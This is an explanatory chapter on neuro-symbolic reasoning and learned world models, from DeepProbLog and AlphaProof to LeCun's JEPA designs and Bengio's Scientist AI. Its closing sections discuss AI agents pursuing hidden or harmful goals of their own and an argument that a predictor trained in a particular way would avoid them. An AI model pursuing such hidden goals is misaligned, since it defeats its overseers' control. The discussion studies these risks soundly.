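The network can learn from pairs of images labelled only with their correct sum, without a label for each digit. If the correct sum is 3, training should push the answer, 0.72, closer to 1. The answer is built from additions and multiplications, so calculus gives its sensitivity to each of the network's outputs. Raising the probability that image A is a 1 by 0.01 raises the answer by 0.009, because the answer contains that probability multiplied by 0.9. Raising the probability of a 7 does nothing, because no digit added to 7 makes 3. *Backpropagation*, the usual method of training neural networks, carries these sensitivities back through the network and adjusts its internal numbers so that it gives similar images a higher probability of being a 1 and a lower probability of being a 7.

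Most examples give little information about either digit, since ten different pairs add up to 9, for instance. But a sum of 0 requires two zeros, and a sum of 18 requires two nines. Once the network can recognise zeros, a sum of 1 identifies the other digit as a 1, and so on for higher digits. Manhaeve and colleagues found that the network learned to read single digits with only the sums as labels. The combined system was also more accurate than a network trained to predict the sum directly from the two images.

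The reasoner here is general in that it can run any ProbLog program. If the programmer changes the rule from addition to multiplication, the digit network needs no new training. Rules can also help with problems longer than those in the training data. Marra and colleagues cite a related system that was trained on short numbers and did better than purely neural systems on longer ones. A person can also trace a wrong sum to the misread digit and correct that digit, though the trace won't show why the network mistook a 7 for a 1.

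The reasoner receives only the network's ten outputs, so it can use nothing about the image except which digit it might be. Similarly, a scan network with the outputs "growth" and "no growth" would discard a new shadow on the patient's lung. The system could fetch every scan and letter in the hospital and still use only the facts for which somebody had defined a symbol and written a rule. It therefore falls far short of using all available data, except in narrow subjects where people know in advance which facts matter.

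### Training without calculus in the reasoner

DeepProbLog's training needs a *differentiable* reasoner, one whose outputs change smoothly with its inputs, at rates that can be calculated. Many of the best solvers aren't differentiable. For example, a small change in a scheduling program's inputs either leaves its timetable unchanged or produces a different one. But Marra and colleagues say it is a common misconception that such solvers can't be used to train a network.

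One way to use them is *abductive learning*, which Wang-Zhou Dai, Zhi-Hua Zhou and colleagues described in *Bridging Machine Learning and Logical Reasoning by Abductive Learning* (2019). Abduction means reasoning from a result to facts that would explain it. Suppose image A is again a 1 (0.8) or a 7 (0.2), but image B is a 2 (0.9) or an 8 (0.1), and the correct sum is 9. The network's best guesses, 1 and 2, add up to 3, so at least one is wrong. Two revisions would explain the 9: 7 + 2, with probability 0.18, and 1 + 8, with probability 0.08. A simple version of the method picks the more likely one and trains the network as if a person had labelled the images "7" and "2". Training needs no derivatives from the solver, which only has to find revisions that fit the rules.

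But the more likely revision may be wrong, in which case the network trains on false labels. *EM-NeSy* (Seibt, De Raedt and Marra, 2026) keeps both revisions and weights them by their posteriors. Their combined probability is 0.26, so 7 + 2 gets a weight of 0.18 / 0.26 ≈ 0.69 and 1 + 8 gets 0.31. The network then trains towards a 69% probability that image A is a 7, up from its earlier estimate of 20%. After the update, the reasoner computes new posteriors from the network's new outputs, and the cycle repeats. This is a form of *expectation-maximisation*, a method statisticians have used since the 1970s to fit models with hidden variables.

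Seibt and colleagues proved that, when the posteriors are exact, their method changes the network in exactly the same way as differentiating through the whole system. The proof is short. Write p(z) for the probability that the network gives to a set of symbols z, and c(z) for the probability that the rules turn z into the correct answer. The system's probability for the correct answer is then P = Σ p(z) c(z). Training raises log P, and its slope with respect to the network's internal numbers is

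slope of log P = Σ [p(z) c(z) / P] × slope of log p(z).

The fraction in square brackets is the posterior of z given the correct answer, so a program that can compute posteriors by any method has everything the network needs.

This lets engineers use a fast existing solver, or an approximate one. For instance, a program could draw pairs of digits from the network's probabilities, keep the pairs that add up to 9, and estimate the posterior from each digit's share among them. With an approximate solver, the exact equality no longer holds, and a poor approximation trains the network poorly. Since computing posteriors is often the slowest part, Seibt and colleagues also suggest updating the network several times for each posterior.

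Their example is a Sudoku grid of 81 handwritten digits, where each training label says only whether the whole grid is valid. A program can list every combination of two digits, but it cannot list all the ways to fill this grid, because there are 9^81, or about 2 × 10^77. A method that accepts any solver can use specialised Sudoku programs, but people must still choose the symbols and write the rules.

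### A reasoner made of soft facts

In *SoftReason*, Wael AbdAlmageed (2026) took the opposite approach and made every step differentiable, including the choice of rules. AbdAlmageed objects to systems that settle on symbols before they reason. If a face recogniser gives a photograph the wrong name and passes on only that name, later steps cannot recover the right one.

SoftReason answers questions about photographs of well-known people. Each question requires following one or more relations in Wikidata, a public database of facts. "In which country was this person born?" might take two, from person to town and from town to country. The system starts with 20 candidate people, places and things, and a vision network weights them by what it detects in the photograph. The system then fills in a table that gives every possible fact of the form "candidate, relation, candidate" a number between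 0 and 1 for how likely it is. With 100 relations, the table has 20 × 100 × 20 = 40,000 cells.

The reasoning consists of three rounds of updates to this table. Roughly, if "born in" links a person to a town with strength 0.9, and "located in" links the town to a country with strength 0.8, their product, 0.72, counts as support for a link between the person and the country. The program combines new support b with an existing value a using the formula 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b), so an existing value of 0.5 and new support of 0.4 give 0.7. Values therefore never fall. The system learns which relations to chain during training, without hand-written rules such as "a person born in a town was born in that town's country".

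SoftReason answered 94.3% of the test questions correctly, compared with 62.4% for the best earlier system that also had to identify the person from the photograph. AbdAlmageed cites its 98.2% score on two-relation questions as evidence that it chains facts. But it scored lower, at 93.2%, on one-relation questions, which should have been easier if chaining is the hard part. The two-relation questions may have had fewer plausible answers. The test set contained no three-relation questions.

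The system uses Wikidata only in training, so it can't use facts added afterwards. It answers from the photograph, the question and what its networks stored in training. A larger table would also be hard to compute, because the number of cells grows with the square of the number of candidates and the work of chaining facts grows with the cube. With a million candidates instead of 20, the table would have 10^14 cells, and each round would take about 8 × 10^18 multiplications. Wikidata has over 100 million entries, so something else has to choose the 20 that matter, which is the relevance problem again.

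### Language models that write the problem

Language models can avoid the need for a fixed list of symbols by creating whatever symbols a case requires, so nobody has to define "missed tablets" in advance. AbdAlmageed describes two systems from 2023, LINC and Logic-LM, in which a language model translates a question into formal logic and a conventional solver works out the answer. In Logic-LM, the model also receives the solver's error messages and can rewrite a faulty translation.

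Theo Olausson and colleagues tested the idea in *LINC* (2023) on ProofWriter, a set of puzzles that ask whether a conclusion follows from a list of simple statements. A language model with 15.5 billion parameters, working with a theorem prover, scored 10 percentage points higher than GPT-4 reasoning in words. GPT-4 gained 26 points when it used the prover. Current models would do better on these puzzles unaided, so a prover might not help them as much. Systems still divide the work this way because a prover doesn't make mistakes partway through a long deduction.

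The prover can use only what the language model writes down. Suppose a letter records that a patient is allergic to penicillins and that a locum has prescribed amoxicillin. A literal translation contains both facts but not the fact that amoxicillin is a penicillin, which the letter leaves out because every doctor knows it. Given only those facts, the prover will correctly report that nothing forbids the prescription. Olausson and colleagues found omissions of this kind among LINC's errors.

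Lionel Wong, Joshua Tenenbaum and colleagues designed a system around the problem of unstated knowledge. In *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models* (2025), they take up the question that troubled Fodor, of how people draw relevant facts from everything they know and still reason about them coherently. They suggest that people first recall what seems relevant and then build a small model of the situation from it. Their *model synthesis architecture* imitates this. A language model takes a description of a situation and writes out in ordinary language what might matter and which things depend on which. It then turns this into a *probabilistic program*, a short piece of code that generates imaginary versions of the situation at random. An inference engine estimates the answer by simulation, using only the versions that agree with the observations.

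The experiments used stories about sports such as tug-of-war. A program for one of these stories might give every athlete a random strength and a random level of effort, add these up for each team, and let the team with the larger total win. When told that a team has beaten two strong opponents, the reasoner raises its estimate of that team's strength. Some stories included details that no programmer would have listed beforehand, and the language model had to work them into the program. The system's predictions matched those of human participants better than the same language model's predictions did when it worked alone, whether or not it reasoned in words first. Because the comparison was with human judgement, it shows that the system reasons somewhat as people do, but not that its answers were right.

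The cancer case shows how much depends on what the language model writes. If the program has no variable for missed tablets, the scan and the blood test raise the chance of resistance to 79%, as before. Suppose instead that the model writes a line saying that one patient in ten misses the tablets. Given the same two results, the program now gives

0.3 × 0.72 / (0.3 × 0.72 + 0.7 × (0.1 × 0.72 + 0.9 × 0.08)) ≈ 0.68.

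Here 0.72 is the chance of both results in a patient who is resistant or untreated, and 0.08 is the chance in a patient whose drugs are working. One extra line lowers the answer from 79% to 68% before anybody has looked at the pharmacy record. It also lets the program calculate how much the record might change the decision, which can justify checking it. But the inference engine can't detect when the line is missing, and 79% would look as exact as 68%.

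A program is easier to correct when the system can test it. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Schema, software that makes a language model write and test programs for unfamiliar games. ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of games that come without instructions, so the player has to discover both the rules and the goal. At each step, the player receives a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and a list of allowed actions. Under Schema, the model first decides which squares form objects and which of their properties matter. It then writes the rules as a program, checks the program's predictions against everything that has happened so far, and rewrites the program if they fail. It plans its next moves by running the program.

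The benchmark's score compares how many actions a system needs with how many a person needs when first playing the game. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% by itself and 95.4% with Schema. A combination of Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 reached 99.0% with Schema. For both Schema scores, Zeng and colleagues reran the games that had gone badly, using a stronger model or a higher reasoning setting, and kept the better score. Newer models need less of the kind of help Schema provides. By November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on the standard test setup and 100% on one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

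Games suit this method because the player can try an action and see at once whether the program predicted the result. A hospital can't try out a drug just to test a prediction, and a patient's response may take three months to show on a scan. Offices fall between the two. Yu Su, chief executive of the AI company NeoCognition, asks why an agent that solves a difficult coding problem can still stumble through everyday digital work. Su (2026), in *Intelligence + Continual Learning = Expertise*, answers that general reasoning has to be combined with continual learning, so that the agent becomes an expert in one setting. A program that records how one office handles refunds could store such expertise, and staff could read and correct it.

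Of the designs that use a separate reasoner, this is the most general, because a language model can write about any subject that people write about. It can use only data that the language model has in its input, or remembers from training, when it writes the program, and the program has to be small enough for the inference engine. A program with a variable for each of a million records would again need the exponential computation that theory predicts for tangled problems. Model synthesis avoids this by leaving almost everything out, so it works only as well as the language model's judgement of what to leave out.

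### Proposing and checking

In both of these designs, a mistake by the network carries through to the conclusion. If the digit network misreads a 7 as a 1, the sum will be wrong. In mathematics, a system can be designed so that most such mistakes only waste time, because a program can check a finished proof however it was produced.

The best-documented example is Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which Thomas Hubert and colleagues describe in *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (*Nature*, 2026). AlphaProof works in the proof checker Lean. Lean displays the statement that remains to be proved, called the *goal*, and accepts commands called *tactics* that transform it. For example, a tactic for proof by induction replaces a goal about every whole number n with two goals, the case n = 0 and the step from each n to n + 1.

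AlphaProof's network has about 3 billion adjustable numbers. Given a goal, it outputs some promising tactics and an estimate of how many more steps the proof will take. A search program tries the tactics in Lean, which rejects any that are invalid and displays the goals that result from the rest. The search mostly explores the branches with the best estimates. A goal needs only one tactic that works, but when a tactic splits a goal in two, both parts need proofs, so the search uses the estimate for the harder part. When no goals are left, the proof is complete, and Lean has checked every step.

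The network first trained on computer code and mathematical text, then on about 300,000 proof steps from Lean's library of human-written mathematics. That was too little to learn from, so the researchers had a language model translate about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean, often in several versions, which produced about 80 million formal statements. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove each one, and the network trained on its successes. This is *reinforcement learning*, in which a system improves by trying things and receiving a score. Many of the translations were inaccurate, but that did little harm because a mistranslated problem is usually still a definite mathematical statement, and proving or disproving it is good practice.

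For the hardest problems, AlphaProof also trains while it is working on them. A language model writes many variants of the problem, such as special cases and generalisations, and the network practises on these until the search can solve the original. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one in number theory, including the hardest problem of the year, which only five contestants solved. Its companion program AlphaGeometry 2 solved a geometry problem, bringing their combined score to 28 points out of 42, enough for a silver medal and one point short of gold. The contestants had nine hours for all six problems, while AlphaProof took two to three days on each of the hardest ones. The score was the first medal-level result by an AI system. By late 2026, Lean was checking AI-written proofs of some of the most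 famous open problems in mathematics.

Experts translated the olympiad problems into Lean by hand. Lean checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but it cannot check that the statement means what the examiners meant, so people have to do that. If a translator forgets to say that n must be positive, AlphaProof may "solve" the problem using n = 0.

Lean can express almost all of mathematics and the behaviour of computer programs, which makes the reasoner very general within those fields. But Lean has no way to check a claim about a particular patient. A hospital could write a checker that compares a drug plan with the patient's recorded allergies. This would catch some dangerous plans, but it would approve a harmful one if the allergy was missing from the record. AlphaProof also takes in no photographs, letters or measurements.

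### The cost of the reasoning step

Separate reasoners can be slow, and in systems like DeepProbLog this is usually because the calculation is large. DeepProbLog compiles its rules into an *arithmetic circuit*, a fixed arrangement of additions and multiplications that a computer can reuse with new probabilities. For the sum of 3, the circuit needs only four multiplications and a few additions. For harder problems, its size depends heavily on how the programmer writes the rules. There are 10^15 pairs of 15-digit numbers that add up to 999,999,999,999,999, too many for a circuit to list. But if the rules add the numbers column by column, carrying a 1 where necessary, each column has at most 200 combinations, and 15 columns have at most 3,000.

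When a problem doesn't divide into columns, the circuit may be too large to compile. Marra and colleagues describe a 2026 method called DPNL that doesn't need a circuit. DPNL fixes one symbol at a time and checks after each whether the answer is already settled. If image A is a 7, for example, the sum can't be 3 whatever image B shows, so the program drops every combination that begins with a 7. This saves a lot of work when a few symbols settle most questions, but very little when nothing is settled until the end.

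A program can also stop early and report bounds, as some counting methods and a version of DPNL do. In the first digit example, the likeliest combination is 1 and 2, with a probability of 0.72. After the program checks that combination, the probability of a sum of 3 must be between 0.72 and 1. The next combination, 7 and 2, has a probability of 0.18 and gives a different sum, so the upper bound falls to 0.82. The third lowers it to 0.74, and the fourth to exactly 0.72. Someone who only wants the likeliest sum can stop after the first step, because the other combinations have a total probability of just 0.28.

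In training, an easier calculation can sometimes replace the full one. Marra and colleagues give the example of protein design, where a system must choose a sequence of amino acids that meets many conditions. With 20 kinds of amino acid and a chain of 300, there are about 10^390 possible sequences, far too many to sum over. The system learns to predict each amino acid from all the others, which requires 300 sums of 20 terms each. A solver enforces the conditions afterwards, when the system designs a new protein. This method has worked on training examples of several thousand interacting amino acids, but it does not produce exact probabilities.

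Computer hardware causes further delay. Graphics chips, which run most neural networks, are fast when they perform the same operation on thousands of numbers stored side by side. A logical search instead reads from scattered places in memory, and each step depends on the result of the last. Wan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *REASON*, found that multiplying matrices, the main operation in a neural network, used 96.8% of a desktop graphics chip's computing capacity, while logical operations used 14.7%.

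Wan and colleagues also timed six complete systems. Symbolic and probabilistic reasoning took between 34.8% and 63.9% of the running time. In AlphaGeometry, whose successor was paired with AlphaProof, it took 63.8% of the time but accounted for only 19.3% of the arithmetic. In LINC it took 34.8% of the time, and when they gave LINC a smaller language model, that share rose to 65.5% while accuracy hardly changed. So as the neural part needs less computation, the reasoner takes up a larger share of the time. Another of the six, the text-editing system Ctrl-G, needed more than five minutes for a single task.

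Better software can recover some of this time. *KLay* (Maene, Derkinderen and Zuidberg Dos Martires, 2024) rearranges an arithmetic circuit into layers so that no calculation depends on another in the same layer, which lets a graphics chip work through a whole layer at once. On the paper's test circuits, this was more than a hundred times as fast as earlier methods. It does not make circuits smaller, so it does not help with problems whose circuits are too big to build.

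Wan and colleagues propose a processor that works alongside the graphics chip. Their software converts both logical formulas and probabilistic models into the same form, a network of simple operations. It removes parts that are redundant or carry very little probability, then splits the remaining operations so that none has more than two inputs. The processor's units are wired as trees, which fit the resulting network. In their evaluation, the design was 12 to 50 times as fast as desktop and portable graphics chips and used several hundred times less energy. It completed a task in 0.8 seconds on about 2 watts.

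Faster reasoning hardware can give a whole system only a limited speedup, because the neural network still takes time to run. In AlphaGeometry, the neural network accounted for 36.2% of the running time. Even if the symbolic part took no time, the whole program would run only about 2.8 times as fast on the same graphics chip.

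## Designs that reason with a learned model of the world

A programmer writes DeepProbLog's rules, and AlphaProof uses rules of logic that people built into Lean. But nobody has written down rules for how a cup slides across a wet table, or for everything that can make a tumour grow. Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton for work on neural networks, want the machine to learn such things itself. It would learn a *world model*, a representation of how the world works that it can use to predict or explain what happens, and reason with it. LeCun wants a machine that acts sensibly in the physical world, while Bengio wants one that only estimates how likely statements are to be true and never acts.

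### LeCun's six modules

In his 2022 position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, LeCun asked how machines could learn mostly by watching, as animals do. He also wanted them to plan at several levels of detail and to reason with the same calculus that trains neural networks. His proposed design has six modules. A kitchen robot that has to put a cup on a shelf can illustrate how they work.

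The *perception* module turns camera images into an estimate of the kitchen's current state. The *world model* predicts how that state would change if the robot took a particular action, and fills in what the cameras miss, such as the part of the cup behind the kettle. The *cost* module gives each state a number, which is higher for worse states. Designers fix part of this module, such as a penalty for collisions, and the rest is a trained *critic* that estimates future costs. A *short-term memory* stores past and predicted states with their costs. The *actor* searches for a sequence of actions with a low predicted cost. The *configurator* adjusts the other five modules to the task, for example by making the perception module track the cup rather than the wallpaper.

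Reasoning in this design is mostly the actor's search for a good action. If the world model predicts that a push would tip the cup over, the actor tries a grip in the model instead. All the modules are differentiable, so the actor can calculate how a slight change to any action would affect the cost. With practice, it can also learn to produce a good action without searching.

The configurator's function is the hardest because it must determine what is relevant, which is Fodor's problem again. LeCun left open how the configurator would learn to break a task into smaller goals.

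### Predicting descriptions instead of pixels

The obvious way to train a world model is to show a network the start of a video and have it predict the rest, dot by dot. A small colour picture of 224 by 224 dots contains 150,528 numbers, most of them useless to the robot. A network trained this way wastes much of its capacity on details like the steam rising from the cup, which curls in ways that nobody could predict, and it usually ends up drawing a grey blur.

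LeCun proposed a *joint-embedding predictive architecture*, or JEPA, instead. An encoder network turns the present view into a list of numbers, called its *representation*, and a second encoder does the same for the view a moment later. A predictor estimates the later representation from the present one and the robot's action. Training reduces the difference between the predicted representation and the actual one. The system doesn't have to redraw the picture, so the encoders can leave out the steam. The two encoders can also handle different kinds of data, and the blog post *A path towards autonomous machine intelligence* (2022) gives the example of video for one and sound for the other.

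If the encoder gives the same numbers for every picture, the predictor is always right but the representation is worthless, a failure researchers call *collapse*. Randall Balestriero and LeCun introduced one remedy, SIGReg, in 2025. It requires the representations of many pictures to spread out evenly in all directions, in a round cloud that is densest in the middle. The program checks that the numbers along each of many random directions follow a standard bell curve. A collapsed encoder produces a single point, which fails every check.

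An encoder may also keep irrelevant details, which is harder to prevent because training by prediction removes only what is unpredictable. For example, it may record a poster on the kitchen wall in detail and neglect the cup, since the poster never moves and is perfectly predictable.

### Planning with LeWAM

In *LeWAM*, Fu, Siebert and colleagues (2026) addressed the poster problem by training one system to predict both what will happen and what to do. Both predictions use the same encoder, so the encoder has to keep the details that matter for acting. The system has about 17 million adjustable numbers, compared with AlphaProof's 3 billion. It learns from recordings of images and actions, some made by experts and some by robots moving at random.

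LeWAM learns to propose actions by *flow matching*. In training, the program mixes recorded actions with random noise, and the network learns which way to change the mixture to recover the actions. After training, the network can turn pure noise into a plausible sequence of actions, usually a different one each time.

To plan, LeWAM receives a picture of the goal, such as a block in its correct place. It proposes five actions, predicts the representation that would result, proposes five more from there, and continues until the plan is long enough. It produces many plans in parallel and improves each one using calculus.

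Suppose a block is at position 0, the goal is at 10, and the model predicts that each unit of push moves the block by 2. A plan of two pushes of strength 1 leaves the block at 4. The squared distance from the goal is then 36, and it falls at a rate of 24 per unit of strength added to either push. If the program strengthens each push by 0.05 times that rate, or 1.2, the block ends at 8.8 and the squared distance drops to 1.44. Repeating this step brings the block to 9.76 and the squared distance to 0.06. LeWAM does the same with representations in place of positions. It then picks the best plan, carries out the first five actions, observes the result and plans again.

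The tests mainly compared LeWAM with LeWM, an earlier JEPA. LeWM draws many random sequences of actions, keeps those it predicts will work best, draws more like them, and repeats. On simulated tasks that involve a lot of contact with objects, success rose from 28.6% with earlier JEPA methods to 89.7% with LeWAM. On one of these tasks, called Transport, LeWM succeeded 2.8% of the time and LeWAM 83.3%. Across all ten simulated environments, the averages were 50.9% and 93.5%. LeWAM also produced plans 32.3 times as fast.

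In most of these tests the goal was 25 steps away. When Fu and colleagues placed it 100 steps away in four of the environments, LeWM's success rate was 10.9% and LeWAM's was 46.2%. A plan of 100 steps needs 20 predictions in a row, each starting from the output of the one before, so small errors can build up. To address this, LeCun proposed a hierarchy in 2022, in which a higher level predicts a few large steps ("reach the shelf") and a lower level works out the movements, but LeWAM has only one level.

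It is also hard to tell how much of LeWAM's success comes from its world model. LeWAM started its search from actions it had learned to propose, while LeWM started from random guesses. On a puzzle task, LeWAM succeeded 80.7% of the time, compared with 44.0% for a system that chose actions without planning. But that system also used a different encoder, so planning may not explain the whole gap.

Hegde, Popov and colleagues at NVIDIA made a closer comparison in *Diffusion-Steering-Based MPC with a JEPA World Action Model* (2026). Their model, which shares the name LeWAM with a different model from the same month, acted about as well as an ordinary action-choosing network of the same size with the same encoder. They also found that planning can exploit the world model's mistakes. If the model wrongly predicts that a violent push will carry the block straight to the goal, a thorough search will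 find that push and choose it. Their planner did better when it searched only among actions that the trained network might propose. According to the survey *World-Action Models for Robot Learning and Control* (2026), the field's core question is whether predicted futures improve control at all, especially in unfamiliar conditions and over long periods.

One advantage of JEPAs over systems that pass symbols to a separate reasoner is that nobody has to list in advance what the encoder can represent. A medical JEPA could take in a scan and a proposed drug, predict the representation of the next scan, and search for the treatment with the best predicted outcome. Its representation might include the new shadow on the lung that a scan network with two outputs would discard. But it would use the pharmacy record only if it had an encoder for such records and had learned in training to use them for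 prediction. LeWAM takes in only a short history of images and a picture of the goal.

LeCun left Meta in November 2025 and founded AMI Labs, a company in Paris, to build world models. LeWAM comes from Fu and colleagues at four universities, not from AMI Labs. The company promises "open publications and open source", and its staff have released some of their work, including EB-JEPA, an open-source library for training JEPAs. Mila, a research institute in Montreal, lists the library among LeCun's publications, and Michael Rabbat, also at AMI Labs, helped develop it. French Tech Journal (2026) reports new JEPA papers alongside the company's hires. EB-JEPA provides tools for building parts of the 2022 design, but there is no sign so far of a public system in which all six modules work together. According to the encyclopedia entry *Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs*, the company is meant to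 remain a research organisation, with no product to sell for about five years.

### Averaging over theories

LeWAM's world model predicts a single outcome. If a cup is equally likely to fall to the left or to the right, a network trained to minimise its squared error will predict something in between, which never happens. LeCun's paper allowed for extra variables to represent different futures, but LeWAM's model has none. Uncertainty is central to Bengio's design, the Scientist AI.

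Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, proposed it mainly for safety. They fear machines that pursue goals of their own, and want one that explains the world without trying to change it. It has two parts. A world model generates theories about what causes what, in ordinary or formal language, and gives each a weight. An inference machine answers questions by averaging the theories' answers according to those weights. As a formula, this is

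P(Y | X, D) = Σ P(Y | X, T) × P(T | D),

where D is all the data, X is the question and its circumstances, Y is a possible answer, and the sum runs over all theories T. P(T | D) is the posterior of the theory, and P(Y | X, T) is the probability of the answer if that theory is true. The formula assumes that a theory contains everything in the data that bears on the question.

In *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, Bengio suggests giving theories starting weights like Solomonoff's, which halve with every extra bit of a theory's length. Bayes' rule then updates these weights using the data.

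The food supplement from the cancer records shows how the average works. If everyone took it, 78% of patients would be stable on the theory that it works, and 60% on the theory that fit patients are simply more likely to take it. Both theories fit the records equally well. If the first is one bit shorter, its weight is 2/3, and the chance that a randomly chosen patient given the supplement will be stable is

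2/3 × 0.78 + 1/3 × 0.60 = 0.72.

Ordinary training does not favor this average, because a network that learned only one of the theories would fit the records just as well. Such a network might answer 78% or 60% with equal confidence. The Scientist AI is supposed to keep both theories and be able to show them to the doctor.

The result depends heavily on the starting weights. If the first theory were ten bits shorter, the odds in its favour would be 1,024 to 1 and the answer would be almost exactly 78%. These lengths depend on the language used to write the theories. Bengio and colleagues call the choice of language an important question, and say it remains open whether Bayesian methods are neutral enough between theories.

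This proposal comes closest to the ideal reading because its target conditions on the whole dataset. A paper on fish oil or an old pharmacy record can shift the theories' weights, however slightly, without anyone first judging it relevant. But theories may be programs of any length, as in Solomonoff's method, so no computer can calculate the exact target.

### A network in place of the sum

Bengio plans to have neural networks approximate both parts of the formula. One network generates theories, and should produce each roughly in proportion to its weight. It can be trained without a list of every theory, because a program can score a single theory by multiplying its starting weight by how well it fits the data. If one theory scores twice as high as another, the network should generate it twice as often, and training corrects the network when it doesn't. *Generative flow networks*, which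 Bengio's group developed, work this way. Even the score may need to be approximated, since a theory rarely includes everything that affects the data.

The inference machine then learns by amortised inference, which means training on simulated cases. A program draws a theory from the first network, simulates some patients under that theory, and generates questions whose answers can be read from the simulation. In the supplement example, two thirds of the simulations would follow the theory that the supplement works, and one third would follow the other theory. A network that predicts well across all the simulations will learn to output 72%.

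Bengio and colleagues argue that such designs would need far less real data than current methods do. The rules of Go fit on about a page, although playing well takes a large network. AlphaGo, the program that surpassed the best human players, improved by training on games it generated from the rules. Similarly, the laws of physics are short, but working out their consequences for a large molecule is extremely hard. The AI would need real data only to identify the right theories, and simulation could supply the rest. However, AlphaGo's programmers already knew the rules, a difficulty that Bengio and colleagues acknowledge elsewhere but leave out of this comparison. Methods of this kind have generally done less well when the machine had to learn the rules too.

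The theory-generating network may also overlook a good theory, because it learns a theory's score only after proposing it. Bengio and colleagues compare this to a person with poor sight trying to find all the world's mountains with only an altimeter. They suggest giving the network every published theory, so that it would at least miss only theories that humans have missed too. The fish-oil treatment was a theory that humans had missed until Swanson proposed it.

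### Who said it, and whether it is true

Most of the available data are text, and people write many false things. A network trained to predict text learns what people would write, which is often a poor guide to what is true. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) therefore propose tagging every record before training. Most records would become *communication acts*, which state who said something, where and when. The system would accept that the person said it, without assuming it was true. The paper reserves a factual form for direct measurements, computed results and proved statements, and for hypotheses whose truth the system has to estimate. A hospital chart would contain mostly communication acts, such as "Dr Lee wrote on 3 May that the patient takes the tablets every day".

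Training then requires the system to explain why people made the claims they did. For each recorded claim X, the system must consider "X is true" as part of the explanation. It can also consider other explanations, such as the speaker lying or copying an old note. The system therefore has to assign a probability to X, even in fields where nobody has measured anything.

One of their examples is a claim in the Flat Earth Society's list of frequently asked questions, that the Earth constantly accelerates upward at 9.8 metres per second squared. This would explain why things fall. Suppose 1,000 web pages repeat the claim, and start, for simplicity, with even odds between a flat Earth and a round one. Say the chance that such pages would exist is 90% if the Earth is flat. It is 30% if the Earth is round, since people can form a group around a false belief and spread it. The pages alone make the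 probability of a flat Earth

0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.75.

Now add some factual records. Instruments show that gravity is slightly stronger at the poles than at the equator, but on a flat Earth accelerating upward as one piece it would be the same everywhere. Say these measurements have a probability of 0.9 on a round Earth and 0.0001 on a flat one, where all the instruments would have to be wrong. The probability of a flat Earth falls to

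0.75 × 0.0001 / (0.75 × 0.0001 + 0.25 × 0.9) ≈ 0.0003,

or about 1 in 3,000.

Another thousand pages copied from the first would hardly change this, because a group that believes the claim will keep repeating it whatever the Earth's shape. But suppose the system treated every page as an independent witness, three times as likely to make the claim if the Earth is flat. The first thousand pages would then give odds of 3^1000, or about 10^477, to 1 in favour of a flat Earth, and no realistic set of measurements could outweigh them. So tagging is not enough, and the system must also discover that the pages have a common source. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation, Bengio said that a group with shared false beliefs is the better explanation, and that training would reward the system for finding it.

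The factual form might not keep its intended meaning. In history or psychology, where almost every record is a communication act, "X is true" might come to mean something like "most experts would say X". Bengio and colleagues reply that training should favour the fact, because a single fact that explains what many different people say is simpler than a separate explanation for each of them. They present this as an assumption that experiments still have to test.

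### What the predictor could know

Bengio and colleagues use this design in a mathematical argument that training is unlikely to produce a predictor with harmful hidden goals. They call the predictor honest if it aims at the posterior given its dataset, but the posterior can be wrong when the data are poor or misleading. More computing power would bring the network closer to the posterior, but it would not supply missing facts. For example, nobody directly observes another person's intentions, so the system could only infer them.

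Their results on accuracy describe what happens as computation grows without limit. The results also rely on the assumptions that the system can express at least one correct theory and that the data reveal more and more about that theory as they accumulate. They don't show how close a network of practical size would come on a particular question. The system is supposed to estimate its own reliability and decline to answer when it is too uncertain, but it may not be able to detect the effect of a theory it has never considered.

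New data are also a problem because the predictor trains on a fixed dataset and keeps no memory between questions. A new patient's chart therefore has to be part of the question, which has a maximum length. Even if the network had learned from every medical paper, it could weigh only the part of the chart that fitted, and something else would have to select that part. The ideal reading would then hold at most for the training data, and the relevance problem would return for the patient's own record.

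For difficult questions, the predictor can use a component called the *Explainer*, which proposes statements that might matter, such as "the patient has stopped taking the tablets". The predictor estimates how likely each statement is and averages over the possibilities. This approach resembles the model synthesis architecture, in which language models write programs, and it has a similar weakness. If the Explainer never proposes that the patient has stopped taking the tablets, the answer accounts for that possibility only if the network does so without that prompt.

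### What exists, and what critics doubt

Bengio launched LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit, in June 2025 to build the Scientist AI, with $40 million from donors, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. The parts that researchers have trained so far are small. In their 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues wrote that networks had generated causal theories only in particular subjects, and only theories short enough for networks much smaller than the leading models. The 2026 paper lists requirements for the tagging process but gives no finished algorithm. LawZero has also tested existing language models, for example on whether they can detect that someone has disturbed their internal activity, but these models are not trained the way Bengio proposes. In July 2026 NVIDIA donated computing resources, which LawZero (2026) described as essential for training and evaluating core parts of the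 system at scale. This suggests most of the large-scale training was still to come.

One objection is that the design would take too much labour and computing. Somebody has to tag an enormous body of text, and the full design calls for training a new network from scratch, because an existing language model would still tend to imitate people. Generating theories and simulated cases would take still more computing. Bengio replies that the raw data would be the same as for current models and that engineers could reuse most of their existing methods. Amortised inference would also reduce the computing needed for later answers. The reply is reasonable, but it gives no indication of how many simulated cases a network would need before its answers about medicine came close to the posterior.

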